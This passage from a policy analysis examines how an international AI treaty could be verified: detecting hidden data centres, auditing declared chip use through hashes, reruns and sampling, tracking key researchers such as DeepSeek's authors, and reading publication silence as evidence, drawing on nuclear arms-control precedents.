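All these signals weaken if an evader splits its chips among several sites. If the state project used 100 sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, the total electricity and cost would stay about the same, but each building would look roughly like a hospital from outside.

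Dividing a project among many sites would make it harder to train one large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and connections between distant buildings are much slower than those within one. Newer methods reduce how much the chips have to exchange, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this low-bandwidth training to make limits harder to enforce. Separate experiments, which seem to take up most of a leading laboratory's research compute, don't need to exchange results with one another, so a project could spread them across sites more easily than its final training run.

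Dividing the work also creates risks for the evader. The distinctive traffic of a training run would stay inside a single data centre, but it has to travel over outside lines when the work is split between sites. Every site also needs its own deliveries and staff, and any employee might talk. If a verifier had an independent 2% chance of finding each of the 100 sites, it would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. That site would hold only 1% of the project's chips, and the verifier could trace the others only if they shared something with it, such as a supplier or a bank account.

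## Checking what declared computers were used for

At a declared laboratory, the verifier knows where the chips are but must find out whether the laboratory omitted or falsely described any of its work in the declaration.

### The chip-hour account

One week of a chip-hour account might look like this for a laboratory with 100,000 H100-equivalents:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 168 hours) | 16,800,000 |
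| Declared jobs | 14,100,000 |
| Recorded idle time | 2,500,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 200,000 |

The gap is only about 1% of capacity, but chips running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, almost 30 times the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

A verifier can check the capacity against the chip register and the idle time against power meters, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one. The declared jobs are harder to check because chip-hours measure how long a chip was occupied, not how much it computed. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a chip may achieve from less than 1% to around 90% of its rated speed, depending on the job and the software. The verifier therefore also needs a rough estimate of how long each job should take.

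Even if the accounts balance perfectly, they don't show what the work was for. Suppose a laboratory runs the same training program twice, on the same chips and for about the same number of hours, but changes one line the second time. The change is ordinary maintenance if the engineers want to fix a fault in a product, but capability research if they want to know whether the new line makes training cheaper.

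For each job, a verifier wants to know whether the chips were training a model or running one, whether they did the job the laboratory declared, and whether that job was prohibited research. Each question is harder to answer than the one before.

### What cloud providers already know

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies check their customers on behalf of regulators, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. A provider knows who is paying and has basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computation a job used.

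This method is the closest to being ready, because providers already collect most of the data. It also reveals few secrets, since nobody has to read the customer's code. But without seeing the code, a provider could confirm only that a customer trained something on 5,000 chips for three days, not that the customer was testing a new method. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider cannot determine details such as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data.

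The records are also less independent if one company is both the developer and the provider, as Google is. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its chips, but the company would then be reporting on itself.

Knowing whether a job was training or inference is not enough to tell whether it was AI research. In reinforcement learning, a model first produces many attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from the results. Research on better ways to run a finished model may involve no training. Low-communication training also weakens one of the clearest signs of training, heavy traffic between chips.

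### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an earlier design that would have given inspectors evidence from the chips themselves. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. Inspectors would see only the snapshot's hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If someone changes the file, the hash no longer matches.

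The laboratory would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. An inspector would pick chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the record of the run that produced each hash. The two sides would check, without exposing the model, whether retraining from this record would produce the same weights. If the laboratory had no matching record, the chip had probably taken part in undeclared training.

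As with missing chips, a modest random sample would probably include a chip from a large hidden run if every chip saved a snapshot, but it could easily miss a run on only a few chips.

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of technical problems to solve rather than a finished system. The scheme needed security features that many existing chips lacked, and it covered large training runs but not small ones or inference. Later designs also rely on hashes and on records of work that a checker can rerun.

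### Several checks on the same chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines several largely independent checks, three of them technical, so that if one fails, the others can still work.

Security features inside a chip could certify which code and data produced a result. This would give the clearest view of what the chip did, but the features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions during 2024. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

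Separate devices could instead read a sample of the data that passes between chips. They would be easier to secure because they would have only one task. But the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips, and simpler versions would read less of the traffic.

Sensors could also measure each chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If a declared job ran unusually slowly or used more power than expected, the chips might be doing something else as well. Such sensors would work with existing chips, but nobody has a reliable way to convert their readings into an amount of computation.

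These checks are for large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than was used in the experiments behind any of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses could go undetected because they fall within the sensors' margin of error. The checks could therefore work as intended and still miss most of the research that a declared laboratory might want to hide.

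### Recording traffic and rerunning samples

Two designs from 2026 record what enters and leaves a data centre instead of relying on its chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put monitoring devices on every cable to the outside world. The first author develops the idea into a complete system in a working paper for MIRI (Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*). It would work like this:

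1. The devices calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The laboratory keeps the traffic itself, with notes on what each part was, such as the answer to a customer's request.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the laboratory has to enter the matching data into a sealed checking server on its own premises.
4. The server confirms that the data match the hashes and reruns the declared job to see whether it gives the same result.
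5. Both sides receive a short verdict and nothing else.

A laboratory could not invent a record afterwards, because the invented data would not match the hash. If it had lost or deleted the data, it would fail the check. The hashes would therefore serve some of the same purpose as the two particles in South Korea, as evidence that could be analysed years later with a better method. Cankaya points out that an evader would have to guess what future software might find in today's records.

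A rerun is useful only if an honestly declared job gives the same result twice. AI chips round numbers at every step, so doing the same additions in a different order can change the result slightly. Cankaya argues that a checker can still reproduce the result exactly if it knows the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. A small test on a model with four billion weights supports this, although the program used in the test was not built for speed. A mismatch might also come from a hardware fault, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

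Inference is easier to monitor this way than training. For inference, the monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips, because they exchange little data with the rest of the data centre. For training, the unit might have to include every chip in the run, or the verifier would need devices on much faster internal connections.

The Oxford design aims to stop the results of a hidden job from leaving the building, but doesn't directly prevent the job itself. This is more useful against a secret model than against secret research. Cankaya considers it much more practical to hold unnoticed leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak, but the result of an experiment, which may be a few numbers, would take less than a second.

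No one has built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya's goal is a full system that states could install within weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. Researchers have found ways to falsify the records that some of these checks rely on, and the proposed defences have had little testing.

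### How many jobs to check

Rerunning every job would roughly double the laboratory's computing bill, so the verifier would check a random sample. If the verifier checks a share *s* of the jobs and *k* jobs are false, then:

Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Each false job escapes with probability 1 − s, and the verifier finds nothing only if all of them escape.

| False jobs | 0.1% of jobs checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
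|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the verifier checks 0.1% of the jobs, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one false job if 3,000 are false, but only a 0.1% chance if only one is false. These figures assume that the verifier recognizes every false job it checks. If it missed half of them, the 95% would fall to 78%.

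Cankaya uses the same formula to calculate how many checks are enough. If 3,000 checks find no failures, a verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the jobs are false, however many jobs there are. Doing that many checks is a small burden for a large data centre. But at a laboratory with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the computing time equals 100 chips running constantly, which is the most the small group has.

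Jobs also differ greatly in size, so sampling chip-hours would be better because larger jobs would be more likely to be picked. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 690,000 of the 876 million chip-hours that 100,000 H100s provide in a year. The verifier would need to check about 3,800 random chip-hours for a 95% chance of finding it. For a set of experiments totalling 10²¹ FLOP, about the median in Barnett's study, the number rises to 3.8 million, or 0.4% of the laboratory's capacity. Rerunning that much would take about 430 chips a full year.

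Checking training would take more compute, because chips in a large run depend on one another and the checker would have to rerun longer stretches. Still, such a sample could make it risky to misreport even fairly small jobs.

Rerunning declared jobs would not help against a laboratory that truthfully declares the code, data and settings of a forbidden experiment but calls it product testing, because every rerun would give the declared result.

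### Recognising prohibited research

A list of approved techniques, like the one in the MIRI draft treaty, would let a verifier ignore a laboratory's stated purpose. Using an unlisted method would be a violation whatever the reason, and a laboratory with a legitimate use for one would have to apply for approval first. This would slow ordinary engineering, and somebody would have to describe each approved method precisely enough for a reviewer to recognise it.

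The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. The Transformer was a new network design, so a reviewer in 2017 with a list of older designs would have noticed it. The Chinchilla rule came from comparing training runs that used a familiar type of model at different sizes and on different amounts of text. Each of those runs could have passed the check.

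A verifier would therefore also have to look for patterns across jobs, such as dozens of runs that differ in a single setting. Research often produces this pattern, but so does a hospital group tuning a model to read scans.

Reviewing all this code by hand would take too many experts, so much of the review would have to be automatic. Baker and colleagues suggest that laboratories divide their training code into standard parts. One part runs the model and scores its answers, another calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, and a third updates the weights according to a simple rule:

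New weights = old weights + a short function of the calculated changes

A program could check the calculation in the second part and limit the length of the function in the third, for example to 10,000 characters. Developers would have most of their remaining freedom in the first part, so reviewers could concentrate there. Baker and colleagues propose this structure to catch falsified training, but it would also narrow where reviewers need to look for new methods, because a new network design like the Transformer would appear in the first part.

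AI systems could do some of the reading. Cankaya describes one project in which a language model reads private files and may output only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In another, a model used readings such as power use and temperature to distinguish training from inference and to estimate the size of the model being trained or run. Recognising a new training method in unfamiliar code is much harder. But a false alarm is less disruptive here than in a search for hidden sites, because the laboratory can often answer it with a document instead of opening a building.

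Reviewers' work would be easier if the laboratory registered each experiment before starting it, recording its purpose, code, data and expected computing time, much as medical researchers register drug trials. The laboratory could give the verifier only a hash of this plan and reveal the plan if the experiment came up in a sample. It could not then invent a harmless purpose after the verifier asked about a job, and running an unregistered job above the size limit would itself be a violation.

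It is difficult to set the threshold for advance reports. The draft treaty's threshold is too high to cover most of the innovations in Barnett's study, especially since each often involved several smaller runs. A much lower threshold would cover thousands of routine experiments, and researchers often change their plans after seeing the first results. Laboratories might respond with descriptions so broad that almost any experiment would fit.

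### Research done by AI systems

If AI systems do the research, much of the evidence will be in people's requests and the systems' answers. OpenAI has rapidly increased the computing power it devotes to internal use of coding models, which suggests that this evidence may soon matter a great deal. A laboratory could run an approved model on declared chips, as its records state, and still use it to design new training methods.

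Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The MIRI system would allow only models on an approved list and would screen a sample of their work for forbidden uses. Cankaya's examples of such uses include fraud, covert influence campaigns and help with weapons of mass destruction, but states could also forbid using the models for AI research.

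Sampling would probably catch parts of such a project. An AI system that works on a research problem for weeks may make many thousands of requests, and checking 0.1% of all requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one from any given 3,000. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips would handle about 17 billion requests a day, so checking 0.1% would mean reading about 17 million a day, which only another AI system could do.

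The reader would then have to work out what each request was for. A request to make a piece of code run faster may come from a bank's software team or from a project to train a stronger model. To tell which, the verifier would often need the surrounding requests, which may contain customers' private data. Cankaya cites Anthropic's system Clio as a precedent. Clio analyses how people use the company's models and shows its staff only general summaries, but Anthropic deliberately keeps the results separate from automatic enforcement.

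### Protecting trade secrets

A laboratory has good reason to keep its code from a verifier who may work for a rival power. A valuable new training method can fit on one page, so even a very small leak could reveal it.

The sealed checking server in the MIRI design is meant to solve this problem. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters inside the laboratory's own data centre, connected to the outside only through controlled links. The laboratory would trust one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last. The clusters would all receive the same data, and a verdict could leave only if they agreed. Optical splitters would let both sides see exactly what was leaving.

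The chips that rerun a job would not be given the result the laboratory had claimed, so a compromised chip could not simply copy it. Each side would compare the results on a simple computer of its own. A cluster could still leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Arms control offers a partial precedent, since researchers have built devices that measure a nuclear warhead and show an inspector only "yes" or "no". But Cankaya reports that after three decades of work, they have not produced electronics that both sides can trust for anything more than very simple tasks. The MIRI design therefore compares several computers that each side distrusts to a different degree.

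A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the private data, would avoid the need for a shared server. These proofs are slow to generate. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself would take about half a second, assuming two FLOP per weight for each token and 40% of the chip's rated speed.

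This may still be practical if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce enough proofs each day to check a fleet of 200,000 chips. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. If all requests used equal computing power, up to about 56 chips' worth of forbidden work could still go undetected. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips.

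The figures apply to inference, and Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs were too inefficient for frontier training. Most current proof systems hide a model's weights but not the design of its network, which could be the secret a laboratory wants to protect. A newer method also hides the design, but only for a simpler type of network.

Estimates of when states could use such tools differ. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya is aiming for weeks or months, but that figure covers installation and assumes that the necessary parts already work. Billing records and advance registration could start much sooner because neither depends on new hardware.

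Both the sealed server and the zero-knowledge proof work best for questions with exact answers, such as whether a given program produced a given file. Whether a computation was capability research has no exact answer, so an expert may have to read the code if an automated reviewer decides that a method is new and the laboratory insists that it is only a variant of an approved one. Both sides would have to accept the expert, who could be an auditor stationed at the laboratory.

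## Keeping track of researchers

Frontier research needs skilled people as well as chips. The argument for detection assumes that few people have the necessary skills. If so, a verifier could keep a list of them and notice when some went to work on something secret.

### How many people matter

Published estimates range from fewer than 150 people to tens of millions because they count different things. For their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors that six developers each listed for one model. OpenAI listed 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. Three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, listed between 168 and 199 each. The total is 2,708, but companies such as Anthropic and xAI don't publish comparable lists, so the drafters estimated that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

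They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. The only evidence they cite is a 2025 interview with David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who put the number of people he would trust with a very large compute budget at under 150. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic skills. The model-sharing site Hugging Face had 8 million users in 2025, and about 4.8 million students have taken one popular online machine learning course.

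Whether tracking is feasible depends on which of these groups is tracked. Suppose 5% of the people on a list disappear from public view each year for ordinary reasons, such as illness, a career change or a job at a company that publishes nothing.

| Who is on the list | People | Ordinary disappearances a year |
|---|---|---|
| Critical researchers | 500 | 25 |
| Technical staff at leading companies | 5,000 | 250 |
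| Attendees of top conferences | 70,000 | 3,500 |
| People with basic skills | 10 million | 500,000 |

A small office could look into 25 cases a year, and probably 250. Looking into 3,500 would take a large agency, and looking into 500,000 would be impossible.

The shortest list is useful only if a hidden project could not manage without the people on it. MIRI's gut estimate is that algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of their present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work. The draft treaty cites a threefold annual fall in required compute. If that progress slowed to a third of its rate, required compute would fall 1.4-fold a year, and a hundredfold fall would take more than 12 years instead of about four. But the estimate is for a whole field that has to make new discoveries without its best people. A secret project could make a lot of progress by copying discoveries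 those people had already made.

### What a verifier could observe

The draft treaty would have verifiers track where researchers work and each state keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones. Much of a researcher's career is visible even without a treaty, since papers list their authors' names and employers, companies advertise jobs, and conferences publish programmes.

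A single disappearance is weak evidence of undisclosed research, but several from the same team are stronger evidence. If 5% of people drop out of sight each year independently of one another, the chance that at least five members of a particular ten-person team do so in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. A list of 5,000 people contains 500 such teams, so chance alone would produce a false alarm about once in 30 years. In practice, false alarms would be more common because people don't leave independently. A founder who starts a company often brings former colleagues along, and a new company may say nothing about its work for a year or more. Records of who has written papers together would still help a verifier decide which cases to look into first.

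Travel is a weaker signal, particularly in China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The reason was reportedly fear that they would reveal secrets, which need not involve a hidden project. If many researchers stop travelling at once, observers can no longer tell whether someone missing from a foreign conference has joined a secret programme or has an employer who holds their passport.

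At a declared laboratory, nobody disappears. The staff working on a hidden project go to the same building as before and draw the same salary. A verifier could ask for an account of working time, similar to the one for chip-hours:

Unaccounted-for staff time = staff employed × hours worked − hours on declared projects

If a laboratory employed 1,000 researchers and its declared projects could plausibly occupy only 850, it would have to explain what the other 150 were doing. But no instrument records what a person is thinking about, and most of the figures would come from timesheets the laboratory fills in itself. Ten researchers on a hidden project would be 1% of the staff, and a manager could easily spread their recorded hours over the declared projects.

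### DeepSeek's authors

The best public test of such tracking is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. Zegart and Johnston looked up all 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and affiliations for 201. From these records, Zegart and Johnston reconstructed the researchers' histories of employers and universities, in some cases going back decades.

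Of those 201, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with a US institution at some point. A "key team" of 31 people had contributed to all five papers. The study also suggests how many people it takes to build a near-frontier model. Of DeepSeek-V3's 197 authors, 148 worked only in research and engineering, while most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance. A state project with 148 such staff would need about 3% of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, which is fewer people than the 250 who would drop out of sight in an ordinary year under the assumption above.

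Two researchers with public data could reconstruct the careers of most of a leading developer's staff within a few months, but they started from a list of names DeepSeek had published. A secret project would publish no such list, and the study doesn't show how a verifier would find its staff without one.

Some of the reconstructed careers are also probably wrong. The US institutions in the study include Pfizer, a cancer centre and Boston Children's Hospital, which appears as a current affiliation. A few AI researchers do work in medicine, but OpenAlex may well have confused some authors with other people of the same name. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) checked OpenAlex's records for 900 Chinese researchers who had published in leading journals. Eighty-seven had more than one profile and 72 had none. In other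 cases, OpenAlex had combined several people into one profile. For example, the profile for Zhiguo Zhang listed three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three different people.

Either mistake would mislead a verifier. If the catalogue splits one person's work between two profiles, one profile may stop gaining papers, and the researcher will seem to have stopped publishing. If it merges two people's profiles, a researcher who never left Beijing may seem to have moved to Boston and back. An intelligence agency could check for these errors in passport and payroll records, but only where it had access to them.

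An update from the Hoover Institution in June 2026 covers seven papers and 356 authors. The key team still has 31 members. The researchers found affiliations for only 271 authors, so the share without a known history rose from 10% to 24%. The update does not explain the rise, but recent graduates are a likely cause. In the first study, the ten authors who had a profile but no affiliation had published fewer than five papers on average. A list based on past publications would miss young researchers like these, and a state that wanted to avoid attention could recruit mainly from this group.

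### Skill that passes between people

Counting experts would be more useful if people could become experts only by learning from other experts. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this is largely true of nuclear weapons because designing them depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not written down and perhaps could not. If weapons designers retired without training successors, their skill would be lost even if every blueprint survived. A state that wanted the bomb again would have to redo much of the original work of inventing it.

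Iran's centrifuge programme shows that missing even a small piece of knowledge can delay a project. Its engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but many of their centrifuges broke apart at high speed because technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the rotors. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, estimates that it probably took them weeks to discover the need for gloves.

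The first atomic bomb is a larger-scale example. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the basic idea was in place by early 1943. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, had thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, but many were solving practical problems nobody had foreseen, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

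If AI research were like this, a verifier who knew where experienced people worked would know where frontier work was possible. Luan's estimate suggests that some AI research is. Running thousands of chips for weeks requires judgement about which settings to try and what to do when training goes wrong, and companies publish less about these decisions than about their successful methods.

But far more of AI research is written down. A training program contains every step that the chips carry out, which makes it more complete than any list of instructions for a centrifuge. A newcomer with the code, the data and enough hardware can repeat the run without having met its developers. Skill may also become easier to acquire over time. An editorial in Nature reported concern that nuclear weapon design skills were eroding for lack of tests, while some British researchers thought the reverse was happening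 in biology. AI seems closer to biology, since published code and open models keep adding to what a beginner can learn alone.

The argument about tacit knowledge requires contact with experienced people but not with Americans, and China has had experienced people of its own for years. DeepSeek's success therefore does not refute the argument, although it is sometimes taken as proof that experience at American laboratories is unnecessary. The company reported that it trained V3 without any irrecoverable failure, so its staff had clearly learned to manage a large run, and more than half of the authors with known histories had never worked or studied outside China. The key team was more international than the rest, as half of the 28 members with known histories had spent time abroad, if OpenAlex identified them correctly.

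The skill a verifier would need to track now exists in many places. A foreign government can see who applies for its visas and works at its universities, but a project staffed entirely from Chinese institutions would not appear in those records. To find such a project, the verifier would need the Chinese government's help or its own sources inside China.

### Former Soviet weapons scientists

The closest precedent for tracking experts dates from the end of the Cold War, when thousands of Soviet weapons scientists lost their income or feared that they would. Western governments worried that Iran, Libya or North Korea would hire them. In 1994 the United States and its partners set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research and thereby kept track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues cite it as a model because their treaty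 would leave many AI researchers without a job.

Carrigan, who reviewed the evidence about 15 years after the Soviet collapse, reports that official US evaluations and academic studies had found slow progress in moving the scientists into peaceful work. Although many scientists emigrated to the West, the feared exodus to hostile states never happened. The programmes may have helped to prevent it, but if re-employment was slow, they were probably not the main reason.

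Carrigan's own explanation is that hostile states were not looking for foreign weapons designers. Countries that built nuclear weapons, or came close, relied almost entirely on their own citizens. They often sent some of them abroad to train, usually under a civilian programme, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Meanwhile, the governments that worried about scientists leaving Russia paid little attention to foreigners arriving there. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

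An AI verifier who watched only for famous researchers leaving famous companies could make the same mistake. Carrigan recommends that states tell the IAEA who goes where to work or train, and an AI agreement could require similar reports about visiting researchers and doctoral students. The DeepSeek study suggests why someone would have to collect these reports centrally. The 49 authors with American experience, most of whom had stayed for only a year, had links to 65 institutions in 26 states. No institution accounted for more than three of them, so none could have seen the pattern from its own records.

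Paying experts to stay in permitted work would also cost more than it did in 1994. A stipend that was generous to an unpaid physicist in Russia would mean little to an AI researcher several companies want to hire. But if the critical group is only a few hundred people, even very high salaries would be cheap compared with the $5 billion that a site for the state project might cost.

### AI systems that do research

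All of this assumes that people do the research. In response to the objection that states would cheat on its plan, MIRI said that AI systems were not yet driving progress, as far as the author knew, and that verification would probably be harder once they were.

The laboratories' own figures suggest that this has begun to change. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

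These figures call for caution because the companies measured themselves and benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure its share of research, since much code is routine. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had a less favorable outcome. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

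Even so, partly automated research could make a hidden project harder to find. Suppose AI systems let 30 people do what 150 did before. The state project could then draw its staff from one institute without leaving a noticeable gap anywhere else. A declared laboratory could give the hidden work to a handful of trusted employees, leaving fewer people who might talk. The small group would gain expertise it never had, although 100 chips can run only a limited number of AI systems doing research and would also have to run their experiments.

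AI systems may also weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. A model that has learned from a laboratory's code, experiment logs and internal discussions could give newcomers advice they once had to get from colleagues, and anyone who copied the model's weights would gain access to the same advice. The number of experts would then be a less reliable guide to where frontier research is possible, and a verifier would rely more on monitoring the chips.

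### The objection to watching scientists

A government that keeps a list of researchers and follows their jobs, contacts and travel could use this information for other purposes, such as punishing critics. Scher and colleagues concede this risk of authoritarian abuse. But they argue that the danger is much greater without an agreement, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts publication of nuclear research. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers, control by several states and openness about how the system works.

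The first reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon. For a more modest agreement, such as one that requires advance notice of large training runs, the tracking would have to add enough to justify the harm to researchers. The second reply shows that such powers are possible, but critics of existing surveillance are unlikely to accept it as a reason for more. The safeguards are more convincing, though they would be hardest to enforce where researchers most need them. The draft treaty, for example, lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but a researcher from an authoritarian state might fear the official from home more than the foreign ones.

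Honest mistakes would do harm too. Funders and universities already use publication records to check whether researchers have ties to organisations on government watch lists. In July 2026, *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*, from the publication catalogue OpenAlex, reported that staff had examined about 2.5 million affiliation entries linked to 192 listed organisations and removed 6,191 false links. One error had linked a division of a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese organisation under US trade restrictions because their names were similar. OpenAlex warns that such errors can delay a grant or start an inquiry into a relationship that never existed.

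The error rate was only about 0.25%, but at that rate 175 of 70,000 conference attendees would come under suspicion by mistake. Zhao and Chen note that different Chinese names often look identical in the Latin alphabet, so researchers with Chinese names would probably be falsely suspected more often than others. OpenAlex advises analysts to treat a match only as a reason to check the original paper.

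A less intrusive system would track organisations instead of people. Scher and colleagues suggest this for the chip industry, where monitoring companies would cost less than monitoring individual engineers. An AI company could similarly report how many researchers work on each project and give names only if an inspector had a specific question. This would protect most people's privacy, but it would not cover anyone who left to join a secret project or a small group.

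A short list of names, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would affect few people directly, but the list might not stay short. As methods spread and AI systems take over more of the skilled work, more people will be able to do research that once required the critical few hundred, and a verifier would have to add thousands of names to keep the same coverage.

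## Publications, silence and unexplained capability gains

The fourth premise of the argument for detection is that experts' work leaves traces. Scientists usually publish what they find, so a verifier could read their papers and notice if they stopped publishing. A Soviet physicist once discovered a secret weapons project this way.

### Flyorov's inference

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a nuclear physicist who had joined the Soviet war effort, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin arguing that the Soviet Union needed one too, according to an account by the historian David Holloway described in The New York Review of Books.

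It is less clear whether his letter made any difference. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The dates favour caution, because Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research in September 1941, the secret police had summarised such reports for Stalin in March 1942, and the decision that founded the Soviet project came only in February 1943. An intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, had also noticed the missing papers. He asked agents abroad to find out where the research was going on, and a verifier would probably use such a clue in the same way.

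The inference worked partly because physicists hated secrecy and had strong reasons to publish, so a long silence needed an explanation. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the episode, describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, asked Enrico Fermi in January 1939 to keep research on nuclear fission quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" That April a group in Paris also refused, because its leader believed in open science and because rivals who published first might get the credit and the funding.

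The field was also small. In early 1939 only the Paris group and the one at Columbia University were doing the crucial experiment on whether fission releases neutrons. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, so a reader in Moscow could follow the subject in a few journals.

Finally, the papers stopped suddenly. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on the subject. If papers appear independently, at an average of λ per period, then:

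Chance of a silent period = e^(−λ)

A field that averages five papers a month would publish nothing in a given month by chance only 0.7% of the time, but a group that averages one paper a year would publish nothing in a given year 37% of the time.

Still, Flyorov could easily have been wrong. Breit's committee acted without the government, whose own uranium committee had been nearly inactive that spring. Someone who noticed the silence in July 1940 and inferred a large American bomb project would have been too early, because the physicists began withholding their results before there was much of a project to hide. In Britain and Germany, scientists had withheld anything remotely military since the war began, so silence about fission was weaker evidence of a bomb project there. Germany did have a project, but Soviet scientists who went there in 1945 found that it had not advanced very far.

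Flyorov also could not tell from the silence what the Americans had discovered. One unpublished result was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for reactors. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly and gave up on carbon.

### How safeguards analysts use papers

The IAEA searches for undeclared nuclear work partly by comparing what a state reports and what inspectors find with other information, including scientific papers, news articles and trade data. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) describe the agency's efforts to combine such sources, especially to support the conclusion that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

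*Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (2014), a poster at an IAEA symposium, says that papers and patents help the agency's analysts understand what technology is available. Such publications are mainly evidence of what people could do. A paper on separating isotopes with lasers shows that its authors know how to use the lasers, but not that they have tried them on uranium.

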